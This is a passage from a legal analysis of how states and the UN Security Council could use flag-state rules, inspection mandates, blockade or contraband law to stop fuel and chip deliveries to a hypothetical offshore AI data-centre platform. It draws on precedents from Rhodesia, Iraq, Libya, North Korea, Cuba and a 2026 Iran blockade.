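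A stronger claim would be that the platform was about to train or release a model that could help someone cause mass deaths. The interest at stake would then clearly be essential. But the International Court of Justice held in 1997, in a dispute over a dam on the Danube, that a peril must be more than possible, although it need not be immediate if it is already certain. Experts disagree about how dangerous such a model would be, and a navy cannot see what the platform's computers are doing. The argument is also a weak justification for stopping fuel deliveries. The platform has at least three weeks of gas in store when a carrier is due, so turning the carrier back would not stop a danger that was only days away. If the danger were months away, there would be time to try other measures.

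### The example platform's ships without consent

What a warship may do with any of the three depends on the ship's papers.

| The ship's papers | What a navy may do without consent |
|---|---|
| Valid flag | Hail and follow |
| Registry denies the flag | Board and check; seizure disputed |
| Different flags on the stern and on AIS | Probably board and check |
| New flag during the voyage | Ask the new registry; if it confirms, boarding is hard to defend |

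The LNG carrier is unlikely to be stateless at the start, because most owners would not risk so valuable a ship, and ordinary terminals and insurers want a valid registration. If its registry struck it off under pressure, as happened to the oil tankers, any navy could board it until it registered under a new flag. An EU force would probably confirm that it had no flag and let it deliver the gas. The United States might seize it, but only if the carrier had broken an American law, such as a sanctions order. The terrorism statute the United States used against the *Skipper* would not apply to an ordinary computing company.

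An operator who expected a boarding and reflagged the carrier between voyages would do best to choose a state with an interest in the platform. A carrier under the Russian or Chinese flag would be much safer from boarding than one that kept switching between small registries.

The ship carrying the server racks would be the better target if it were stateless, because its cargo could give the United States a law to enforce. The United States claims that its export controls apply to the chips wherever they go, and in its view no flag state could object to their enforcement on board. Many of the governments that require a link beyond statelessness would not accept the chips' American origin as enough. If the ship had a valid flag, the navy could not open a container, and the US government would have to wait until the ship entered a port or the flag state agreed.

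The supply vessel is the most likely of the three to have poor papers. States need not keep their smallest craft on the international register, and a boat hired at short notice might have an expired certificate. The *Saiga* ruling suggests that neither fact alone makes a boat stateless. If the boarding officer finds that the boat is properly registered, he must leave, even if he has seen GPUs among the supplies.

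## Asking the Security Council for an inspection mandate

If a ship is properly registered and its flag state refuses a boarding, only the UN Security Council can overrule the refusal in peacetime. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council may determine that a situation threatens international peace and then authorise states to stop ships of any flag. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Charter gives that duty priority over other treaties, including UNCLOS.

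The Security Council can authorise inspections of any cargo, including natural gas, and require every ship registry to cooperate. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) gives its participants no such power. The Council also has wide freedom to decide what counts as a threat to international peace. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one, so it could make the same finding about a data centre that was training a dangerous model.

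The obstacle to an inspection mandate is the Council vote. A resolution needs votes in favour from nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member's abstention does not block it.

### Past mandates by strength

Wilson, in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, ranks maritime mandates by how far they override other states' authority. The strongest let navies enter a country's territorial sea and scuttle ships. Others let navies board ships on the high seas without the flag state's consent, or require them to seek consent but let them board even if they don't get it. The table covers the high-seas mandates and adds some weaker texts.

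| Resolution | Operative words | Flag state's role | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 221 (1966), Rhodesia | "prevent, by the use of force if necessary" | none | ended |
| 665 (1990), Iraq | "halt all inward and outward maritime shipping" | none | ended |
| 2292 (2016), Libya | "inspect", after "good-faith efforts" to obtain consent | navies must ask; effect of a refusal disputed | boarding power expired in May 2026 |
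| 1874 (2009) and 2375 (2017), North Korea | "calls upon" states to inspect "with the consent of the flag State" | must consent or send the ship to port | in force |
| 1540 (2004), weapons of mass destruction | "calls upon" states to "take cooperative action" | unchanged | in force |

### Oil for Rhodesia and trade with Iraq

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain in 1965 under a white minority government, and the Council asked states to stop selling it oil. Rhodesia was landlocked, and its refinery received crude through a pipeline from Beira, in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. In April 1966 a British frigate met the tanker *Joanna V* on its way to Beira but had no authority to stop it by force. The tanker anchored off the port on 5 April with its cargo still aboard.

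Four days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 221 (1966)* called on Britain to keep oil for Rhodesia out of Beira, by force if necessary, and empowered it to arrest the *Joanna V* if the tanker unloaded there. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including France and the Soviet Union. The next day another frigate turned away a second tanker, the *Manuela*.

The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira until Mozambique became independent in 1975. It intercepted 47 tankers and let 42 continue after checks. No oil reached Rhodesia through the pipeline, but much arrived overland from South Africa and from another Mozambican port, which the mandate did not cover. A British inquiry later found that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had helped to supply this oil. The example platform could not avoid a patrol by switching routes, because its gas must arrive by sea at a single mooring, whichever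 port it comes from.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council gave navies a broader mandate. *Security Council resolution 665 (1990)* called on states with naval forces in the area to halt all inbound and outbound shipping to check cargoes and destinations. Boarding officers did not need to suspect a particular ship. The resolution did not use the word "force" but called for "measures commensurate to the specific circumstances". China said that it did not understand the phrase to include force, but the navies fired warning shots and landed boarding teams by helicopter. By the end of the war in early 1991, they had boarded nearly a thousand ships and diverted about fifty.

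### Libya and the *Roseline A*

Mandates since then have usually given the flag state a larger role. For 12 months, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2292 (2016)* let states inspect ships on the high seas off Libya if they had reasonable grounds to believe the ships were breaking an arms embargo. They first had to try in good faith to get the flag state's consent. If they found arms, they had to seize them and could divert the ship to any port that agreed to receive it.

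Operation IRINI, an EU naval mission, began using this mandate in 2020. That November the German frigate *Hamburg*, working for IRINI, stopped the Turkish-flagged *Roseline A* on its way to Misrata. IRINI gave Turkey four hours to reply and added a fifth at the Turkish embassy's request. An armed team then landed on the ship by helicopter. The team had found no arms when Turkey objected and IRINI stopped the search.

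The EU and Turkey disagree about when the team boarded and whether Turkey had replied by then. *Like pirates* (Talmon, 2020) sets out both accounts. According to the EU, the team landed at 14:30 GMT, having heard nothing from Turkey. According to Turkey, the team landed at 14:45, a minute after Ankara had refused. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), Turkey called the deadlines arbitrary and said that the captain had also refused. In another circulated letter (United Nations, 2020), Turkey said that a military attaché had told IRINI about three hours before the boarding that "no time constraints could be imposed upon Turkey". Just before the boarding, a Turkish official added that his country had never accepted the four-hour rule in the SUA Protocol. On this evidence, Turkey had replied before the boarding but had not consented, and it did not clearly refuse until the last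 minute.

Lawyers also dispute whether a clear refusal would have mattered. Five months before the boarding, a German minister told parliament that IRINI could not search a ship against the flag state's will. Talmon argues that it could, because the resolution obliges states only to try to obtain consent and to report afterwards whether the flag state cooperated. If a refusal ended the power to board, he argues, the mandate would work only against flag states that did not reply, which would hardly ensure the "strict implementation" of the embargo that the Council wanted. He also points out that the Council preserved the flag state's exclusive authority "with respect to any other situation", which implies that it had limited that authority in this one.

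Talmon's reading fits the text better. But the navies using the mandate did not follow that reading, and China said at the time of the vote that inspections should take place only with consent. A government that wants to board despite a refusal would need a mandate that explicitly permits it.

### How the Libya mandate lapsed

The Council renewed the Libya mandate unanimously every year until 2022, when Russia began to abstain. In May and November 2025 China abstained too, and the Council renewed the mandate for only six months each time. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes Russia's and China's complaints about IRINI's effectiveness and transparency. Libya opposed renewal in early 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Libya Sanctions* (2025), but the United Nations meeting record shows that in November France told the Council that the Libyan authorities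 agreed to renewal.

France and Greece, which had drafted the renewals, did not submit another, and the power to board expired in late May 2026. The arms embargo remains in force. Ean Libya's *مجلس الأمن يوقف تجديد التفويض الأممي لـ«عملية إيريني» في ليبيا*, citing the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, reports that diplomats feared a veto. Libya Security Monitor's *Operation IRINI continues after UN mandate expires without extension request from EU* (2026) adds that EU officials had discussed separating the mission from the UN to free it from Russian interference.

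IRINI can still collect evidence of arms smuggling, visit ships whose masters agree, and board ships to check their flags under the right of visit. It can no longer search a properly registered ship for arms without consent. Ireland withdrew its four personnel because its law requires a UN mandate, according to The Irish Times' *McEntee expresses ‘deep regret’ over non-renewal of EU Mediterranean naval mission* (2026).

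Little may have changed in practice. Since 2020, Operation IRINI had questioned about 24,000 ships by radio but boarded only 33 to look for arms, and it seized cargo three times (EUNAVFOR MED IRINI, 2026). The political damage may last longer. In August, Russia's foreign ministry accused the EU of using IRINI against oil shipments that served Russian interests (RIA Novosti, *МИД*, 2026). In October, the EU extended the mission to March 2029 and tasked it with monitoring Russia's shadow fleet (Naval News, *EU Renews Operation IRINI to 2029*, 2026). Russia is now less likely to accept another mandate that European navies would carry out.

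### North Korea and consent

The Council has never authorised a boarding under its North Korea sanctions without the flag state's consent. After the country's second nuclear test, Resolution 1874 of June 2009 called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas with that consent. A flag state that refuses must order the ship to a convenient port for inspection. In 2017 the United States proposed letting navies use "all necessary measures" to stop listed ships, but dropped the idea because China and Russia objected. Resolution 2375 instead lets the Council's sanctions committee consider listing a ship if its flag state neither consents nor sends it to port. If the committee lists the ship, the flag state must deregister it. Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, requires states to impound ships in their ports that they reasonably suspect of breaking the sanctions.

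States have reported few seizures to the Council. In 2016, the North Korea committee recorded only three letters about interdicted shipments (UN Security Council, 2016).

The duty to send a ship to port would be useful against the example platform's LNG carrier because it would take the carrier off its route.

Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, gives navies even less authority. After China objected to the word "interdict", the Council called only for cooperation against trafficking, consistent with international law. Several members worried that a Chapter VII resolution might still be read as permission to use force, and Britain assured them before the vote that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

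### Rationing fuel

The Council has tried to cut off fuel in two ways that matter for the example platform, by denying it to suspect ships and by limiting what a country may import.

Resolution 1874 bars states from letting their nationals, or anyone on their territory, refuel a North Korean ship that they reasonably suspect of carrying banned goods, unless the need is humanitarian or inspectors have checked the cargo. The first test came within days, when the freighter *Kang Nam 1* left Nampo on 17 June 2009, apparently for Myanmar, and an American destroyer followed it. Singapore, where the ship might have refuelled, said that it would act if the ship arrived with banned cargo. The *Kang Nam 1* turned back in late June and was home by 6 July. Nobody boarded it, and nobody outside North Korea knows whether it turned back because it lacked fuel, because the destroyer was following it, or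 because Myanmar no longer wanted the cargo.

A refuelling ban could strand the cargo ship bringing the racks to the example platform if the voyage was long. It would hardly affect the LNG carrier, because most modern LNG carriers burn gas that evaporates from their own cargo.

In 2017 the Council also limited North Korea's fuel imports. It capped refined petroleum at two million barrels a year in September and cut the cap to 500,000 in December. Crude oil has a separate cap of four million barrels. Suppliers must report deliveries of refined products to the committee. The Council banned natural gas liquids, a term that normally covers propane and butane but not LNG. The omission hardly matters for North Korea, which has no LNG terminal, but a resolution about the example platform would have to name LNG.

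North Korea soon got around the caps. In October 2017 the Hong Kong-flagged tanker *Lighthouse Winmore*, which had loaded in South Korea and declared Taiwan as its destination, pumped about 600 tonnes of oil into a North Korean ship at sea. South Korea detained the tanker when it returned to port. The Council's panel of experts on North Korea published an American estimate that up to 3.9 million barrels of refined products had arrived in the first ten months of 2019, nearly eight times the annual limit. For 2023 the panel reported about 1.5 million barrels by mid-September. These estimates depend on how full the tankers were, and China and Russia disputed the evidence, but the higher figures leave little doubt that North Korea exceeded its limit. In 2024 researchers using satellite images concluded that Russia alone had supplied more than a million barrels since March.

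The caps on North Korea's fuel imports probably made fuel more expensive and harder to get, but they worked badly once a neighbour was willing to ignore them. A cap on the example platform would be easier to check. If the platform switched to diesel, it would burn the equivalent of North Korea's annual allowance of refined petroleum products in about 17 days, and satellites could see every tanker that came alongside.

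The Council still uses a narrower method for Libya. Under a 2014 resolution, states may inspect ships that the Libya sanctions committee has listed for smuggling petroleum, as Security Council Report's *Libya* (2026) explains. In April 2026, the Council unanimously renewed this power until August 2027. The committee can also impose other measures, including refusing a ship entry to ports, banning services to it and returning its cargo, according to the energy news service MEES (2026). It most recently added a ship to its sanctions list on 24 November, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026).

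Listing would suit LNG carriers because an operator could not easily replace one. However, the committee decides by consensus, so any of the Council's 15 members can block a listing. Britain's attempt in April to give regional forces such as IRINI a larger role in enforcing the oil measures failed after Russia, China and the African members objected.

### Clauses for the example platform

A mandate that avoided these problems might read as follows in plain words.

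1. The Council, acting under Chapter VII, determines that the platform at the stated position is a threat to international peace and security.
2. All states shall stop their nationals, their ships and anyone on their territory from supplying the platform, or any replacement for it, with LNG, oil, other fuel, AI chips, servers or spare parts for them.
3. The ban does not cover food, water, medicine, safety equipment, crew changes, or up to 250 tonnes of diesel a month for the people on board.
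4. On the high seas, a state may stop and inspect any ship that it reasonably believes is carrying banned goods to the platform. It shall first notify the flag state and wait four hours. It may then board even if the flag state has refused or has not replied.
5. The boarding state may seize banned chips and parts. It may send a ship carrying banned fuel to a terminal that agrees to receive it.
6. The boarding state may use force only as far as the inspection or diversion requires, and shall protect the crew and the sea.
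7. These powers do not apply to warships or to government ships on non-commercial service.
8. The boarding state shall promptly report its reasons, the flag state's reply and the result to a committee of the Council.
9. The supply ban lasts until the Council lifts it. The power to board lasts 12 months, and the Council may renew it.
10. This resolution applies only to this platform and creates no rule for other ships.

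Clause 4 settles the argument over the *Roseline A*, so it is the clause China would be most likely to strike out. A consent-only version would still help against the LNG carrier if it kept the rule from the North Korea sanctions that a flag state refusing inspection must send the ship to port. The Council would have to adapt the rule, because an ordinary port cannot take an LNG cargo.

The diesel allowed under clause 3 would generate about two megawatts, enough to run about 13 of the operator's 6,700 racks if all of it went to computing. None of the clauses would affect the gas already in storage, so the platform could run at full power for several weeks after the vote. The Council could shorten that period by also ordering the flag state of the platform's storage ships to have the ships shut off the gas.

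The time limits in clause 9 matter because of the veto. Any permanent member can block the renewal of a mandate that expires, or block a resolution to end one that does not. China and Russia are unlikely to accept open-ended boarding powers, so the draft gives an expiry date only to the part they would find hardest to accept.

### What the Council can agree now

Other recent Council votes on sanctions suggest that these clauses would face strong opposition. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American proposal to lower North Korea's cap on refined petroleum to 375,000 barrels and its cap on crude to three million. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had documented breaches of the caps. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but the panel's mandate ended on 30 April. The sanctions continue because they have no expiry date. Eleven governments,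 including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

Permanent members can disagree about whether a resolution is in force at all, as they do over the Iran sanctions. When the Council lifted those sanctions in 2015, it agreed that they would return 30 days after a party to the nuclear deal complained of serious breaches, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. China and Russia therefore could not veto their return. France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025. Only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old resolutions came back on 27 September. China, Russia and Iran maintain that the three governments had no right to use the procedure and that the sanctions are void.

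The restored measures include a 2010 resolution that provides for high-seas inspections with the flag state's consent and bans refuelling suspect Iranian ships. Permanent members now tell small registries opposite things about their duties when they receive a request under it. China and Russia will probably be slow to agree again to a procedure that takes away their veto.

The Council can still agree on ship inspections when no powerful state backs the target. On 30 November 2026 it voted unanimously to renew high-seas inspections against al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, for another year. But the new text removed Somali territorial waters from the mandate, according to allAfrica's *UN Security Council Renews Al-Shabaab Sanctions, Tightens Measures Against Weapons and Financing* (2026). Mereja's *UN Security Council renews al-Shabaab sanctions on Somalia* (2026) reports that China welcomed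 the change and Russia questioned whether the inspections helped at all. Objections based on a coastal state's sovereignty would not apply to a platform on the high seas, but objections from flag states would.

The Council's decision would therefore depend more on who owned and used the example platform than on what it was computing. China would have reason to veto a mandate against a platform that served Chinese companies, and the United States would be similarly reluctant to let other navies stop deliveries to an American one. A company without such backing might get little sympathy, especially if its model had already caused harm. If the permanent members agreed, the Council could act before the next gas carrier arrived. It acted within four days of the *Joanna V* reaching Beira.

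The United States and China are not close to an agreement on stopping ships. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could help them recognise a platform that worried both. Agreeing that AI can threaten peace would be a much larger step, and for a mandate to pass, Russia would also have to refrain from a veto. At the Council's first formal meeting on AI, in 2023, Russia questioned whether the subject belonged there.

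If a veto blocked a mandate, supporters could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly can recommend that states stop supplying the platform, and a large majority might persuade some registries and exporters to comply. But its recommendations do not bind flag states, so a navy would still need a flag state's consent to board its ships.

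## Blockade and contraband in wartime

Even without Security Council authorisation, a state at war, called a belligerent, has two powers over properly registered foreign merchant ships that no state has in peacetime. It may declare a blockade, which closes an enemy's ports or coast to all ships, whatever they carry. It may also capture contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy that could help it fight. Both powers extend to the ships of neutral states, which have stayed out of the war. A government that is not at war does not gain these powers by considering a data centre dangerous.

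### When the law of naval warfare applies

Most of the rules are customary. The best-known restatement is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). It is not a treaty, but navies and courts often use it as a guide. Its rules bind the parties to an armed conflict at sea "from the moment armed force is used".

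The US Naval War College issued the second edition of a newer guide, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, in 2025. James Kraska, a co-author, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that, under the manual, any armed force by one state against another, however slight, creates an international armed conflict. It is unsettled whether the law on capturing ships then applies in full immediately. Excessive force in ordinary maritime law enforcement does not create such a conflict. A coastguard that boards a Liberian gas carrier too roughly may therefore break the law, but it does not start a war with Liberia or gain wartime powers.

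The platform's operator cannot be a belligerent in such a conflict, even if it employs armed guards, because it is not a state. But if the platform's flag state sent a frigate to escort the carrier and the two navies fired on each other, the intervening government could claim powers over neutral ships that it lacked before the fighting. It would still have to justify its use of force under the UN Charter, which allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

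Outside a war, declaring a blockade can be a serious breach of the law. In 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 3314, which defines aggression to guide the Security Council. Its list of aggressive acts includes blockading a state's ports or coasts, whether or not anyone has declared war. A platform that belongs to no state has no such ports or coasts, so cutting off its supplies would not clearly fall under that item. The list also includes attacks on another state's "marine and air fleets". Boarding one carrier is probably too minor to qualify, but systematically seizing one country's gas carriers might.

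The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law classes an embargo, unlike a blockade, as an economic sanction rather than an act of war, so a government may close its own ports to the platform's suppliers without coming close to meeting the definition of aggression.

### The 1962 quarantine of Cuba

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy decided to stop further deliveries by sea. Justice Department lawyers advising on whether he could declare a blockade had warned that Cuba and other countries could challenge one at the United Nations and the Organization of American States (OAS), and that foreigners could challenge it in American courts.

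Kennedy called the operation a "quarantine", but the formal order, the White House's *Proclamation 3504* (1962), used the word "interdiction". From 24 October the navy was to stop deliveries of surface-to-surface missiles, bombers, bombs, air-to-surface rockets, warheads and the equipment to support them. The Secretary of Defense could add other classes of goods.

The 1962 quarantine of Cuba left out fuel at first, though officials were to keep that decision under review, according to a JFK Library record of 23 October. The State Department's *Standing Committee Paper*, an undated planning document, had described a limited blockade that might cover only offensive weapons or all war supplies, including fuel. It estimated that a full blockade could bring economic chaos to Cuba in about three months. In *Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay*, Hilsman (1962)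 reported to the Secretary of State that on 25 October the Soviet tanker *Bucharest*, when asked, told the Americans it was carrying fuel, and they let it go on.

The United States did not claim to be at war during the Cuban quarantine. It argued that the OAS had recommended the measure under a regional defence treaty. But the Soviet Union was not a member of the OAS, and the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement action by regional bodies. Some American officials privately doubted that the operation was lawful. Most American jurists who wrote about it in the next year or two defended it, but later opinion has been mixed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *rx naval quarantine* described blockade as a right of belligerents alone, but noted how closely the quarantine followed its rules.

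Most of the Soviet ships that might have carried weapons turned back, so nobody tested the legal argument for the Cuban quarantine by force. *Proclamation 3507* (Kennedy, 1962) ended the quarantine on 20 November.

A government could announce a "quarantine" of AI chips bound for the example platform and cite the 1962 quarantine of Cuba as a precedent. Using that word would not give the government any power over a Liberian ship that it did not already have. The precedent is also weaker for gas than for chips, because the United States let fuel through to Cuba even while it was trying to get nuclear missiles removed.

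### What makes a blockade lawful

A belligerent must meet several conditions before neutral ships have to respect its blockade. The table lists the conditions in the IIHL manual and what each would involve if a navy could blockade a single platform.

| Condition | What the blockading state must do | At the example platform |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Announce the start, duration, place and extent, and the time neutral ships have to leave; notify all belligerents and neutral states | Easy: one position, few ships |
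| Effectiveness | Actually prevent access; this is a question of fact | One or two warships might be enough |
| Impartiality | Apply it to ships of every flag | The navy would have to stop its own country's ships too |
| Neutral access | Leave neutral ports and coasts open | None nearby |
| Relief | Let medical supplies through, and essential food if civilians lack it | Inspect the small supply vessel and let the stores pass |

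The blockading ships may stay some distance from the blockaded coast. They may capture a merchant ship that they reasonably believe is breaching the blockade, and may attack it only if it clearly resists capture after a warning. A blockade is unlawful if its only purpose is to starve civilians, or if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage.

The San Remo and Newport manuals disagree about relief. Under the San Remo rule, the blockading state must let in food and other essentials if the civilian population is short of them, though it may search the ships and set conditions. The Newport Manual finds no evidence that custom requires this, and concludes that the blockading state is at most forbidden to refuse a qualifying relief organisation's request arbitrarily. Even under the stricter San Remo rule, the platform's crew would be covered only if it counted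 as a "civilian population", which is doubtful for a few dozen or few hundred workers who could leave by boat.

### Whether a platform can be an enemy coast

Every standard definition of blockade refers to land. Heintschel von Heinegg's *Blockade* notes that the 1856 Paris Declaration, the first general treaty on the subject, dealt with access to "the coast of the enemy". Tucker's *Blockade* describes closing all or part of an enemy's coast. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) requires a port or coast that belongs to the enemy or is occupied by it. Heintschel von Heinegg's *Naval Blockade* includes airfields, which are also on land.

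The example platform is a group of barges on water that no state can own. UNCLOS similarly provides that offshore installations do not count as permanent harbour works when states measure their maritime zones from the coast.

A belligerent could reply that those rules divide the sea between states and have nothing to do with war. It could argue that a blockade exists to close the places where an enemy receives goods by sea, and that ships unload at the platform just as they do in a port. This argument is reasonable for an oil terminal a few miles off the enemy's shore, which most navies would treat as part of the coast, but it is much harder to make for a mooring a thousand miles from any enemy territory. No state appears to have declared a blockade of such a place, and the better view is that the law does not allow one.

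A blockade would have less advantage over contraband law here than it usually does. According to *Naval Blockade* (Frostad, 2018), a blockade takes precedence over contraband law and is the only one of the two that reaches an enemy's exports. The platform exports its computing by satellite, so a blockade would not stop those exports. Its remaining advantage would be that a navy could turn back neutral gas carriers without having to show that the gas was contraband.

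A blockade of the enemy's home ports would not stop the platform's resupply unless the supplies came from those ports. A carrier sailing from a neutral terminal to the platform would never approach the blockaded coast.

A navy could also declare a special zone around the platform, but under the San Remo rules the same law applies inside a zone as outside it, so a neutral ship would not become liable to capture merely by entering. Belligerents do have a customary right to control neutral ships in the immediate vicinity of naval operations, so a warship fighting near the platform could order a gas carrier to keep clear. Using that right for months with no fighting would amount to a blockade.

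### Contraband and its destination

Contraband law can apply where there is no coast. Under the San Remo definition, contraband is goods "ultimately destined for territory under the control of the enemy" that may be useful in armed conflict. A belligerent must publish a reasonably specific list of the goods it will capture. Goods not on the list are "free goods", which it may not capture. The list may not include certain goods, such as medical supplies and, in most circumstances, clothing and essential food for civilians.

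Traditional law divides contraband into two classes. Absolute contraband consists of goods used primarily for war, such as shells, and a belligerent may capture it on the way to any part of the enemy's territory. Conditional contraband consists of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as fuel and trucks. A belligerent may capture these only if it also shows that they are going to the enemy's armed forces or government. The distinction weakened in the two world wars, when governments controlled most imports. Britain's list of September 1939 put fuel of every kind in the absolute class. The San Remo definition does not mention the two classes.

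Because the definition of contraband refers to where goods are "ultimately" destined, shippers cannot protect them from capture by unloading in a neutral port. If server racks travel from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to an enemy port, a belligerent may capture them on the way to Malaysia if it has evidence that they will continue to the enemy port.

A platform on the high seas does not fit this definition well, because it is not territory. Read literally, the definition does not cover server racks bound for a barge that the enemy's defence ministry operates. That seems wrong, since the rule is meant to keep useful goods out of enemy hands, and a navy would almost certainly reject this reading. Tucker describes contraband law more broadly, as limiting what an enemy can receive. A belligerent could avoid the argument by writing its list to cover goods destined for the enemy "or for any vessel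 or installation under its control". Neutral governments might object that the belligerent was rewriting the definition, but they would have trouble explaining why the barge should be exempt.

A warship may visit and search a neutral ship outside neutral waters if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is liable to capture. If searching at sea would be unsafe, as it might be on a loaded LNG carrier, the warship may first send the ship to a suitable port or area. If the warship captures the ship as a "prize", a court of the capturing state decides whether the state may keep the ship or cargo.

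### The blockade of Iran

The largest recent test of these rules began in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. On 2 March Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. On 13 April US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, began a blockade of all Iranian ports and coastal areas, including oil terminals, that applied to ships of every flag. Warships enforced it east of the strait, in the Gulf of Oman and the Arabian Sea. Ships travelling to or from other countries could still pass, as could humanitarian cargoes after inspection.

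American forces turned back 14 ships in the first 72 hours of the Iran blockade, according to *U.S. Expands Iran Blockade With Global Boarding Powers, Broad ‘Contraband’ Crackdown* (Schuler, 2026). On 16 April the US Navy issued a further notice claiming the right to visit, search and seize, anywhere outside neutral territory, all Iranian vessels, vessels suspected of carrying contraband, and vessels under US Treasury sanctions. The claim over sanctioned vessels has little support in the law of war.

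Three days later a US destroyer stopped the *Touska*, an Iranian-flagged container ship reportedly bound for Bandar Abbas. When the ship refused repeated orders to turn away, the destroyer fired warning shots and then fired into the engine room, and marines boarded. The *Touska* was liable to capture on two separate grounds, as an enemy ship and as a ship heading for a blockaded port.

The blockade's first phase ended on 18 June, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. The two governments soon disagreed about shipping through the strait, and the memorandum stalled, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines*. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026) gave public notice on 13 July, and enforcement resumed the next day at 4 p.m. Washington time. The notice satisfied the rule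 that a state must announce a blockade's restart as well as its beginning.

| Period | Ships redirected | Ships disabled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 April | 14 | – | Schuler |
| 13 April–18 June | more than 140 | 9 | CENTCOM |
| 14 July–27 November | 158 | 6 | Fabian |
| Both phases | about 300 | at least 15 | sum of the above |

During the first phase, CENTCOM also let through more than 50 ships supporting humanitarian aid. *US military says it disabled commercial vessel* (Fabian, 2026) quotes a CENTCOM statement of 27 November that gives the most recent totals. The day before, an American aircraft had hit the stern of the *Pacific Archer*, a Palau-flagged bulk carrier that had left Bandar Abbas and ignored several warnings, according to CENTCOM. The crew were unharmed.

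In June an American strike on the tanker *Settebello*, a blockade runner, killed three Indian sailors, and the head of the International Maritime Organization condemned the attack. The ship's flag is uncertain. MPR News' *U.S. military says it disabled another ship* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives it as Guinea-Bissau's in one sentence and Palau's in the next. The San Remo rules allow an attack on a neutral blockade runner only after a warning and a clear refusal to stop. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to spare the crew.

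The pace of redirections has slowed. Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026) reported the 130th redirection of the second phase on 5 October, an average of about three every two days. In the next 53 days, CENTCOM added 28, or about one every two days. Shipowners may have stopped trying to run the blockade, or more ships may be getting past it. CENTCOM does not count the ships it misses, so its figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

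Iran still rejects the blockade. According to Al-Monitor's *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026), an adviser to Iran's supreme leader vowed in late November to break the blockade and keep the strait shut.

### The contraband notice of 16 April

JMIC's *Blockade Update* (2026) reproduces the notice, a recent official list that covers most of what a gas-powered data centre needs. JMIC, the Joint Maritime Information Center, passes security information to merchant ships. Under the notice, weapons, ammunition, military vehicles and similar goods are absolute contraband. Goods with civilian uses are conditional contraband, and nearly every category has its own test.

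| Cargo for the example platform | Entry in the notice | When it is liable to capture |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | microelectronics and integrated circuits | if circumstances indicate a military end use |
| Complete racks | computing systems | if circumstances indicate use in military command, intelligence or cyber warfare |
| Turbines and generators | power generation equipment | if they would support military infrastructure or the "war-sustaining economy" |
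| Diesel and fuel oil | refined petroleum products | no separate end-use test |
| LNG | not named | unclear |

These categories apply only to goods bound for Iranian or Iranian-occupied territory, so they would not cover chips headed for an Iranian-owned barge in the middle of the Indian Ocean. The same notice defines contraband more loosely, as goods "destined for an enemy", and American lawyers would no doubt rely on that phrase.

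The United States claimed less authority over computers than it might have, because its tests for chips and racks are fairly strict. A boarding officer who found 72-GPU racks bound for an Iranian university would need some sign that the armed forces would use them. Under the San Remo definition, it would be enough that the racks were heading for enemy territory and could be useful in war.

The claim on fuel was broader. The notice lists petroleum because of its "essential role in military operations" and its contribution to the war-sustaining economy, regardless of who will use it. LNG is not listed, perhaps because Iran has vast gas reserves and no need to import any. The drafters called the list "non-exhaustive", so they might say that it includes gas by implication. That would defeat the purpose of publishing a list, which is to let neutral shippers know in advance what a warship may take.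 Schuler reports the same worry among shipowners and insurers, because a ship's cargo, ownership or destination can now each lead to a boarding far from the Gulf.

### Objections and the American case

Mark Nevitt, a former US Navy lawyer writing in Just Security, considers the original port blockade lawful because the United States announced it, applied it to ships of every flag and had enough ships to enforce it. He mainly objects to the notice of 16 April, which called several kinds of operation a blockade. A worldwide blockade would fail because it would have no stated limits and no navy could enforce it. The United States does not need one to capture Iranian-flagged ships, though, because a belligerent may take enemy merchant ships anywhere outside neutral waters.

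He is more critical of the treatment of oil. In the past, oil counted as conditional contraband only if it was going to the enemy's military. Iran mostly exports oil, and those exports are not destined for the enemy. The United States therefore could not easily justify boarding the *Tifani* by calling its cargo contraband.

The United States has long held that an enemy's main sources of income can be legitimate "war-sustaining" targets if they pay for the war. The Newport Manual gives this view some support. According to the Lieber Institute, its second edition concludes that, if Ukraine was behind the 2022 attacks on the Nord Stream gas pipelines, the pipelines were lawful targets because they contributed to Russia's war-sustaining effort. Many other states require a direct contribution to military action. Even on the American view, the income argument explains why a navy would want to stop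 oil exports but does not make them contraband. Blockade law is a better basis for stopping them, since a blockade covers ships leaving as well as arriving.

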